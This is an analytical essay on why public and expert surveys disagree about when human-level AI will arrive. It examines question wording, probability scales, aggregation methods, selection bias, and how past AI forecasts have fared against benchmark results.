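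The public may not react to the format as researchers do, though. People with no view who are asked how likely HLMI is within ten years can fall back on 50%, which looks like a belief that it is coming soon, but they have no similar default when asked to name a year. Walsh's non-experts, who chose years, put a 50% chance 22 years away, while GovAI's respondents put it within about ten, the reverse of the pattern among researchers. The two surveys also differed in their samples and definitions, so this is only weak evidence. A proper test would randomly assign members of the public to one format or the other.

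### Percentages, odds and answer bands

The scale on which people answer can matter even more than the format. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 912 college graduates, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 was 5%. The institute then asked people from the same sample again. It showed them ten probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

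The choice of scale changes how the public compares with specialists. In percentages, the graduates' 2% lay between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, which Grace and colleagues also report. On the other scale, the graduates' estimate was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'. But only the graduates answered on both scales. Specialists' answers might have changed too, though probably by less, since they are more used to working with probabilities.

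The institute changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell from its result which change lowered the estimates. In the forum discussion about LEAP, the report's author argued that the result reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, which he distinguished from the wording effects people usually worry about.

That distinction matters for HLMI. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can choose only from a few small whole numbers, and even 1% is far higher than 1 in 15 million, whereas someone who thinks HLMI is about as likely as not can easily write "1 in 2". A scale with examples might well lower the public's estimates for HLMI, but nothing suggests that it would lower them by a similar factor.

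GovAI asked the public to choose from bands of probability, so a respondent who thought HLMI was impossible was still counted as giving it a chance of a couple of percent, while the researchers could type 0%. This raises the public's estimates only slightly. Even if everyone who put the chance of HLMI by 2028 below 20% had meant zero, the average would have fallen by less than two points, and the median would not have changed.

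People who picked 50% because they had no view are a more serious problem, but they don't account for the roughly 39% of GovAI's respondents who chose a band above 60% for 2028. Among the 2023 researchers who gave a probability for ten years ahead, at most about 15% put it above 50%. So the public's early dates don't depend only on people who had no view.

In the Swedish survey, the answer options probably led people who expected machines to do all jobs to choose earlier dates. Five of the six periods on the list were within 20 years, and the sixth covered everything later. People who are unsure often take the range of options as a guide to what is reasonable. The researchers could enter any number, and their median for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years. The Swedish minority's median of about 11 years might have been higher if the list had included periods such as 50 to 100 years.

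The median non-expert chose 2040, but the middle of Walsh's list of dates lies between 2050 and 2075. Non-experts drawn towards the middle would have given dates later than 2040, so the list is unlikely to have made the public's predictions look early.

### "Never" and "already"

Surveys also differ in how they treat people who answer "never" or "already". The 2023 American survey left out people who answered "never" and counted "already" as zero years, and both choices make the public's forecast look earlier. The AI Impacts survey of that year gave researchers no "never" option, so some entered absurdly large numbers instead. The researchers' median for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but Adamczewski gives the mean as about 457,000 years. AI Impacts kept these people in its aggregate forecast, where their probability curves stay near zero for centuries and lower the average. The 19-year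 gap between the American public and the researchers therefore comes from comparing a public sample that leaves out its firmest doubters with a researcher sample that includes them. If 10% of people answered "never" for human-level AI, as they did for sentient AI in the same year, correcting this mismatch would probably narrow the gap by a few years at most.

Leaving out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century sometimes makes the experts' forecast look earlier, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert date for AGI.

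When researchers can answer either "already" or "never", "already" can be the more common answer. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can achieve it, according to Playtech. The median of all answers falls at the start of the three-to-five-year band. Excluding those who answered "already" moves it to near the end of that band, perhaps two years later.

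The wording of the question and the counting of answers explain little of either of the two older gaps. Walsh's survey offered both groups "never" as an answer. GovAI's survey did not, so people who firmly doubted that human-level AI would arrive had to choose the lowest probability band, and their answers stayed in the results.

### Turning many answers into one forecast

The gamma curve that AI Impacts fits to each researcher's three answers has the formula

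$$F(t;k,\theta)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx.$$

Here $t$ is the number of years from now, $k$ sets the shape of the curve (a larger value means a longer delay before it starts to climb) and $\theta$ stretches it over a shorter or longer period. $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. If a researcher gives probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the years $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, the computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise

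$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j;k,\theta)\bigr)^2,$$

which is the total squared distance between the curve and the three answers.

Averaging such curves year by year can give a quite different date from taking the median. Suppose five people give these chances of HLMI:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 95% |
| Person B | 80% | 90% |
| Person C | 30% | 50% |
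| Person D | 20% | 35% |
| Person E | 10% | 20% |
| **Mean** | **46%** | **58%** |
| **Median** | **30%** | **50%** |

The median answer reaches 50% at year 20. The mean of the same answers is 46% at year 10 and rises 12 points over the next ten years, so on a straight line it reaches 50% at about year 13. The mean gets there earlier because A and B are very confident, and it depends on how far they are from everyone else, while the median depends only on their being above the middle.

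The effect reverses in later years. Once most people are nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived, the few who still put the probability close to zero pull the mean down. For every question he examined, Adamczewski found that the mean gave earlier dates than the median for low probabilities and later dates for high ones, so the mean makes researchers as a group look less certain than the median does.

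For full automation of labour, few researchers hold a view close to the average, because the probabilities they give for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%. The averaged curve crosses 50% at about 2110 in his calculation and doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski also checked the gamma curves. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and for more than 15% of the answers he examined, the fit was extremely poor. One researcher gave a 90% chance by 150 years from now, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast, so the poor fits distort some individual forecasts but have little effect on the headline date.

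He made a much bigger change by treating tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. The pooled median gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle date is 26 years later than the usual figure of 2047, almost entirely because of the pooling. He worried that publishing two separate dates lets readers choose the one they prefer, and they do seem to prefer the date for tasks. Among 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

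Adamczewski would rather not reduce the survey to a single year, and recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates along with the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave chances from 1% to 60%. This is good advice for describing what researchers think. Pooling answers across wordings is less useful for a comparison with the public, because each member of the public answered only one wording and is most naturally compared with researchers who answered the same one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

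A difference in how the answers were combined can't have produced the 2018 gap, because GovAI used the same method for the public's answers that was used for the researchers'. The method could still have affected the two groups unequally, but if so, it probably made the gap smaller. In the table of answers for set years, the public's mean and median for ten years ahead are both 54%, while the researchers' mean is 18% and their median is 10%, so averaging brought the researchers closer to the public.

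### What is left of the 2017 and 2018 gaps

Wording and counting explain none of the 22-year gap Walsh found, because he asked both groups the same question and counted their answers the same way. The main reasons to doubt his result are who answered and what they had just read.

In GovAI's survey, the public's easier definition probably explains only a small part of the 35-year gap, since a 34-year gap remained when researchers answered under a similar definition in 2019. The mixture of formats and the averaging probably hid part of the gap. The percentage scale may have exaggerated it by giving people without a view an easy answer of 50%, but that doesn't explain the four in ten who answered above 50%.

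The public would probably have given much earlier dates than researchers in 2018 under any reasonable wording, but the size of the gap is far less certain. An exercise about surgeons and truck drivers can help to move specialists' dates by decades, so what GovAI's respondents read earlier in the questionnaire may also have moved theirs by many years. Adjusting the definition or the arithmetic can't remove that effect.

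## Does knowing more about AI make people expect it later?

Walsh thought specialists expected human-level AI later than the public did because they knew about technical obstacles that other people missed. If he was right, lay people who know more about AI should give later dates than those who know less, and specialists who work closest to the problem should give the latest dates.

### Well-informed members of the public

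In GovAI's 2018 survey, Americans with computer science or engineering degrees considered HLMI by 2028 only slightly less likely than other respondents did.

Fors Connolly and colleagues measured knowledge more directly, by asking Swedes to rate how much they knew about AI and its possible impact on a four-point scale from "no knowledge at all" to "very good knowledge". They then calculated the correlation between these ratings and the dates people gave. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.02 for machines that can do all jobs as well as humans. It was 0.14 for superintelligence beyond human control, so people who rated their knowledge higher put superintelligence slightly later. Self-rated knowledge had no significant link with the dates for the other four developments in the survey, such as mass unemployment.

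A correlation of 0.14 means that knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in the dates, and even this may partly be an effect of age. Older Swedes rated their knowledge lower and also expected superintelligence sooner. If $K$ stands for knowledge, $D$ for the date and $A$ for age, the correlation between knowledge and date among people of the same age is roughly

$$r_{KD\cdot A}=\frac{r_{KD}-r_{KA}\,r_{DA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{KA}^2)(1-r_{DA}^2)}}=\frac{0.144-(-0.314)(-0.190)}{\sqrt{(1-0.314^2)(1-0.190^2)}}\approx 0.09.$$

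Only about 320 people gave a date for superintelligence, and in a sample of that size chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.09.

These correlations cover only people who expected the development, which for "all jobs" was little more than a quarter of the sample. Knowledge may matter more to whether people expect AI to change anything than to when they expect it. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents into three groups by their answers on unemployment, democracy, living standards, medicine and superintelligence. The smallest group, 11% of the sample, mostly expected none of these changes. People who rated their knowledge as good or very good had 2.78 times higher odds of being in the most positive group than in this sceptical one. The sorting did not use the question about jobs, but if the same pattern holds there, knowledge makes people more likely to expect machines that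 could do all jobs, the opposite of what the obstacles explanation predicts.

Self-ratings are also a poor measure of knowledge, because people who know little may not realise how little they know. Murphy and colleagues used an objective measure, but of forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI. They checked how accurately 832 members of LEAP's public group had answered 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, such as the closing price of Meta's shares on a particular day. The more accurate half of the group expected less progress than the less accurate half in 28% of the 68 forecasts about AI, and more progress in 22%. In the remaining 50%, the difference was not statistically significant.

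### Specialists in different fields

Specialists also differ in what they know. Robotics researchers deal every day with the difficulty of handling physical objects, one of the obstacles Walsh named. Yet the date by which his robotics experts saw a 50% chance of human-level AI was only four years later than the date his AI experts gave.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, researchers who work on AGI gave the earliest date for human-level AI. They should also know the obstacles best, since they are trying to build it.

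| Group | Replies | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of the AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 |
| Attendees of the conference on philosophy and theory | 43 | 2048 |
| Most cited authors in AI | 29 | 2050 |
| Greek association for AI | 26 | 2050 |

Most of the AGI attendees did technical work, so a lack of technical experience doesn't explain their early date. Most of the people at the theory conference did no technical work, yet their date was within two years of the most cited authors'. The groups also disagreed about how to build HLMI. For example, 46% of the AGI attendees but none of the most cited authors thought that whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) was among the most promising approaches. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

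With only 26 to 72 people in each group, a difference of ten years could be partly luck. However, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found the same pattern. In the summer of 2018, they approached random attendees at two general AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. Of the 164 people who finished the survey, 45 came from the Prague event. The respondents forecast when AI would be able to do various shares of all the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human.

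Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the conferences while holding job, region and gender constant. Their model uses the logarithm of each person's 50% forecast. If these are natural logarithms, the Prague attendees expected to wait about half as long as the others for systems that can do 90% or 99% of tasks. Differences between students, academics, engineers and executives were not significant at the 5% level. All these characteristics together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the dates, so most of the disagreement was between people who were similar in these respects.

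LEAP covers a wider range of professions. Its computer scientists presumably know far more than its economists about how AI systems work, but forecasts differed between fields barely more often than they would by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute chose all of the participants as people whom policymakers might consult about AI, so the economists may know a good deal about it too, which weakens this evidence.

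LEAP's participants also wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, more than a million of them from the public. The reasons that Murphy and colleagues quote in their main results come from experts, so they don't show which obstacles the public overlooks. But they suggest that specialists know more reasons to expect both delay and speed, which would explain why expertise doesn't push forecasts in one direction. Experts who expected few self-driving taxis pointed out that engineers have to adapt the technology to each city, down to individual intersections. Those who expected many noted that Waymo, the leading American operator, was more than doubling in size every year. On AI progress in general, some experts cited limits on energy and training data, while others cited METR's measurements of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete was growing.

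The obstacles explanation does seem to fit one of LEAP's questions. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of new drug sales in 2027 than experts did. Experts with low forecasts wrote that approval usually takes more than ten years and that, as far as they knew, no such drug had yet started the last phase of trials. Someone who has never heard of these delays could easily overestimate the 2027 share. But the gap disappeared for 2030, and for 2040 the experts expected the larger share, so knowing about the delays made them more cautious about the next two years but not about the long run.

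### Who chooses to work on AI

AGI researchers may have expected AGI to come early even before they knew much about it, since people who think it is centuries away have little reason to build a career on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about AI researchers in general and, more strongly, about AGI researchers. It estimates that this effect makes their predicted dates decades earlier.

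A simple model shows how strong the self-selection would have to be. Suppose that people's expected dates follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the share $p$ of the population with the greatest interest in AI enters the field. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between interest in AI and expecting it early. The average date among those who enter is then earlier than the population's by

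$$\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p},$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off the top share $p$. If $\sigma$ is 20 years and one person in a thousand enters, a correlation of 0.1 makes the experts' average date about 7 years earlier, and a correlation of 0.3 makes it about 20 years earlier.

Even a fairly weak link between expecting human-level AI early and choosing to work on it could matter, because so few people become AI researchers. The strength of this link is unknown, since none of these surveys asked students for their dates before they chose a field and again some years later. The surveys therefore can't rule out that AGI researchers give early dates partly because they know more, for example about promising methods that other researchers ignore.

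80,000 Hours recommends surveying a broad group of published researchers as one way to reduce selection effects. This only partly solves the problem, because those researchers also chose to work on AI.

Self-selection makes the older gaps harder to explain. It should lead experts to expect human-level AI sooner than the public does, but in 2017 and 2018 they expected it decades later. If self-selection had moved researchers' dates ten years earlier, whatever made them more cautious than the public must have moved those dates later by the whole gap plus ten years.

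The newer results fit better with the idea that people who expect a lot from AI tend to work on it. Experts in LEAP expect more progress than the public on most questions. When Karger and colleagues asked about economic growth under rapid AI progress, people who work on AI also expected more growth than economists did.

### Published predictions

Researchers have also compared experts with other people by collecting predictions from books, papers and the press. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. It reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts' dates, and that both groups most often expected AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If this is right, it would be strong evidence that knowing more about AI makes no difference to when people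 expect it.

But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their published data had no column identifying experts. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about the method behind each prediction. In that column, 62 of the 95 predictions were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert had given no further reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The other 33 predictions, which they counted as non-expert, included some by experts who had given arguments. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted in both groups.

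AI Impacts had sorted an edited version of the same data by the kind of person who made each prediction. The table gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the shares that Armstrong calculated after learning of the error.

| Who made the prediction | Median date | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
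| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers again gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, this time by 18 years. People outside the field gave by far the latest dates, the reverse of what Walsh and GovAI found.

The "others", though, had published a view on the future of AI, so they are not a sample of the public. Some people may write about human-level AI because they think it is impossible or remote. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the predictions in the median column were made over a span of at least 12 years, so the groups may also have been writing at different times.

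Published predictions are probably biased toward early dates as well. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, so the later dates go unpublished. AI Impacts knows of only one other plausible large bias in AI predictions, self-selection, and neither bias would make experts expect AI later than the public does.

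### Explanations that don't depend on expertise

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argue that people often answer "50%" when they mean "I don't know". This could make a public with no opinion seem to expect HLMI soon. But it can explain only part of the early dates in GovAI's survey, because many respondents chose a probability range well above 50%.

The idea that people fall back on 50% also doesn't fit LEAP's results. If it were right, the public's answers should be well above the experts' whenever the experts give a low probability. One LEAP question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, six of them unsolved at the time of the survey. Experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the public's answers were largely similar. Experts also gave a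 32% chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave 22%, which is further from 50%. The members of the public in LEAP had practice at forecasting and wrote out their reasons, so their answers are weak evidence about the people GovAI surveyed. None of the surveys asked people who answered 50% what they meant by it.

The effect of news and fiction is harder to assess, because none of these surveys compared people who had seen different coverage. All of Walsh's non-experts, for example, had just read about a computer that plays poker. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry may have encouraged Swedes to expect medical breakthroughs from AI, as 82.6% did. The prize partly went to the makers of an AI system that predicts protein structures, but it was announced on 9 October, less than two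 weeks before the survey closed, when most people had probably already replied.

Media coverage could also explain why the public might expect slower progress than experts do. Stories about machines beating champions might make people expect human-level AI soon, while stories about AI inventing facts and about broken promises might make them doubt it. Because coverage could explain either result, this explanation is of little use until someone measures what people have read and watched.

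Chatbots can't explain the early dates people gave in 2017 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. They could have affected later answers in either direction, since a fluent conversation may make human-level AI seem close and a silly mistake may make it seem far off. Murphy and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of Americans said they used AI products. Many people may therefore judge AI from little or no experience, while experts follow the best systems closely. This could explain why the public expects less progress.

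These surveys contain only indirect evidence. In the Sentience Institute's 2024 comparison, the sample with more experience of AI was less likely to say that sentient AI already existed. But the samples differed in other ways, and the question wasn't about dates. To test this directly, researchers could give some people a few hours with a current system, then compare their predicted dates for human-level AI with those of people who had not used it.

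People may also picture different machines when they read the same definition. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the specialists' median date for a 50% chance was 10 years away for systems that can do half of all paid tasks, 25 years away for 90% of tasks and 50 years away for 99% of tasks. If lay people who read "almost all tasks" picture a machine that does about half of paid work, while researchers picture one that does 99% of it, the two groups could give dates 40 years apart even if they agreed completely about the speed of progress. That is a larger gap than in either of the older surveys.

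This would also help explain why the public's forecasts don't look early in LEAP, where most questions have exact rules that leave less room for interpretation. It doesn't explain why the public expects less than experts there, rather than the same amount, though the current levels shown with the questions may account for some of that difference. None of the surveys asked lay people to describe the machine they had in mind.

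## Which group has been closer so far?

Nobody can yet say whether experts or the public predicted the date of human-level AI more accurately, because it hasn't clearly arrived and most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Some narrower forecasts about AI have known outcomes, and experts mostly underestimated progress in those. Only a few of these forecasts include answers from the public.

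### How much one outcome can tell us

GovAI's respondents gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing by 2028. If 2028 ends without it, that won't prove them wrong, because they gave that result a 46% chance.

The outcome will still favour one group, depending on how likely each thought it was. Researchers surveyed in 2019 under a similar definition gave HLMI a 5% chance by 2030, so their chance for 2028 can't have been higher than that. The ratios between the two groups' probabilities are roughly

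$$\frac{0.95}{0.46}\approx 2\ \text{ if HLMI does not exist by 2028,}\qquad \frac{0.54}{0.05}\approx 11\ \text{ if it does.}$$

So if HLMI did not arrive, that would favour the researchers by only about two to one, while its arrival would favour the public by about eleven to one or more.

The public's other date, 2026, is the year its aggregate forecast reaches 50%, and neither result can refute a forecast of even odds. The median non-expert in Walsh's survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, so its absence at the end of that year wouldn't refute that forecast either.

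In the 2023 survey of the American public, the median guess was that the first AGI would arrive in two years, or about 2025. That date has passed, but nobody can say whether the guess was right, because the survey team didn't define AGI and some researchers say it already exists.

Judging a group's probabilities properly takes many forecasts. If the probabilities are reliable, about 54% of the events given a 54% chance will happen. HLMI is a single event, so for now most of the evidence has to come from the narrower questions.

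### Forecasts with known outcomes

The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They worked in teams for four months and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out, as Rose Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI results that later occurred.

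| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

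All four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The experts' figures probably come from very few people, since only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI in the same tournament.

The specialists' advantage did not extend to climate technology. Experts in that field expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The real figure was about 10,000. Specialists in both fields expected more change than the superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

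The institute also scored a sample of educated members of the public, who did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the clearest comparison of accuracy between the public and specialists, but it combines all the subjects, including nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and the institute gives no separate score for the public on AI. The tournament's participants also had months of discussion and prizes for good reasoning, so some of their advantage may come from effort instead of expertise.

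Even the specialists' record was modest. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Their short-term accuracy was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks, including those from AI. The public's poor score is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the dates it predicts for human-level AI.

The tournament's forecasts about more general AI have not been resolved yet. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and five AI experts gave a median of 9%. Participants also forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was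 2046.

LEAP's experts later made a similar mistake about programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, reaching the 2030 forecast years early. According to a comment under the institute's post, the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven points, which makes the jump less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The institute doesn't report a public forecast for this test.

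### The one direct comparison

LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May 2026, just before the survey closed.

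If that remained the best result of the year, the public would be closest. A result between 3 hours 12 minutes and 3 hours 27 minutes would put the experts closest, and anything higher would put the superforecasters closest. In his November 2026 commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing 4 hours for the same Mythos preview. If he is right, the superforecasters are already closest and the public is furthest away.

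Later models have probably gone well beyond all three forecasts. METR's original chart showed the length of tasks doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Had that pace continued from May, the year would end at about

$$3.1\times 2^{7.75/4}\approx 12\text{ hours}.$$

The experts' forecast would then be too low by a factor of 3.5 and the public's by a factor of four. Both groups would have underestimated progress so badly that the small difference between them would hardly matter.

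METR's measurements are also too rough to separate forecasts half an hour apart. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Timothy Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A result on the new tasks may not be comparable with the figure that LEAP's participants were forecasting.

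Their dates for eight-hour tasks (2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public) should be a better test, because the groups disagreed far more. At METR's earlier pace, AI would have reached eight hours by about the end of October 2026. Naam's figures imply that an extrapolation from other test scores puts OpenAI's recent models at about nine hours, but neither estimate is a METR measurement. If METR does confirm eight hours at 80% success before the end of 2026, the public's date will have been about 11 years too late and the experts' about four.

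### Researchers' dates have moved towards the public's

Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the year by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042, only three years later than the year Walsh's non-experts gave in 2017. GovAI's respondents still seem to expect HLMI much earlier than the researchers do.

The move suggests that researchers in 2016 expected too little progress, at least in the opinion of those who answered later. It does not by itself show that they had reasoned badly. A forecaster who has taken all the available evidence into account should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If $p_t$ is the probability given now and $p_{t+1}$ the one given later, then on average

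$$E[p_{t+1}\mid \text{evidence at } t]=p_t.$$

Surprising news can still cause a large revision, as ChatGPT may have done. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious, because they suggest that people keep reacting too little to new evidence. The results on MATH, MMLU, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Olympiad all surprised experts in the same direction, so the dates researchers now give for human-level AI may still be too late.

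Superforecasters also seem to have moved their forecasts earlier. After the 2022 tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, according to Hadshar. In 2026, the answers of LEAP's superforecasters implied about a 40% chance by 2047. Part of the change comes from the definition, because the earlier question required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, while LEAP's leaves out physical work.

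But a forecast that moves toward another one becomes more accurate only if the other one was right. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether experts are responding to real progress or continuing an old tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. That tendency can't explain the date researchers gave in 2016, which was 45 years away, but the dates they gave in 2023 and 2024 were 24 and 18 years away, within the usual range. Later surveys could help distinguish the two explanations, because if researchers are following a habit, their date will keep getting later as the years pass.

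Even if HLMI arrives early, the public may have been right for poor reasons. GovAI's respondents gave similar middling probabilities to HLMI and to a range of unrelated risks. Anyone who gives roughly even odds to everything will seem far-sighted about the things that happen and alarmist about the rest. Expecting rapid progress does not in itself show insight, since people who expected it in carbon capture were badly wrong. The public's forecasts would have to be accurate on many questions, including ones where little changed, to show that the public had understood something about AI that researchers had missed.

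LEAP gives a reason to doubt that the public knew in 2018 that AI would progress faster than specialists thought. If it had known, one might expect it to predict faster progress than experts again in 2025 and 2026. Instead, LEAP's public respondents expected less progress than experts on most questions. LEAP surveyed different people, though, so this is only weak evidence about GovAI's respondents.

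### Walsh's reasons for caution

Walsh named three areas in which AI and robotics were still weak in 2017: understanding natural language, common-sense reasoning and handling physical objects. Progress since then has varied widely across the three.

The greatest change has been in language. Frey and Osborne's program estimated an 89% chance that technical writers' jobs would be automated. Walsh rejected that estimate because computers were far from writing long technical documents. That reason no longer holds, since language models have drafted most of RAND's report on AGI under human direction. Scores on QuALITY, which tests whether a system has understood a long text, also rose faster than most forecasters expected.

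Progress on common sense is harder to judge, because the term covers so much. Current chatbots can ask the kind of questions a travel agent asks, which was GovAI's example in 2018. They remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus doubts that the Mythos preview could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, though he doesn't report testing this.

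There is much less evidence of progress in handling objects. METR's tasks and OpenAI's research measurements concern work on a computer, so rapid gains there are weak evidence about robots. LEAP's slow-progress scenario, written in 2025, includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while most adults can load one in any home.

Walsh's advice to dampen public expectations would therefore have left people less prepared for what chatbots can do, but not obviously wrong about robots. The new AI winter he feared had not arrived by late 2026. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster" offering, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the company's median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Disappointment could still follow this heavy spending.

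The forecasts about occupations run until early 2037, and just under half of that time has passed. People still work as economists, engineers and technical writers, but this doesn't favour the experts, since the non-experts who expected those jobs to be automated by then could still be right.

### Does AI already meet GovAI's definition?

The best argument that AI already meets GovAI's definition is that machines only have to beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, which is a low standard for skilled work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A randomly chosen adult would complete almost none of these tasks. AI could therefore fail at more than half of an AI researcher's tasks and still be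 far better at the job than the median human, which is the definition's literal standard.

AI also seems to be contributing to some of the most skilled work. METR spent several weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use.

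This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the faster progress. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, which falls short of AI doing their jobs.

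AI has done less well in tests of ordinary professional work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI ability. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

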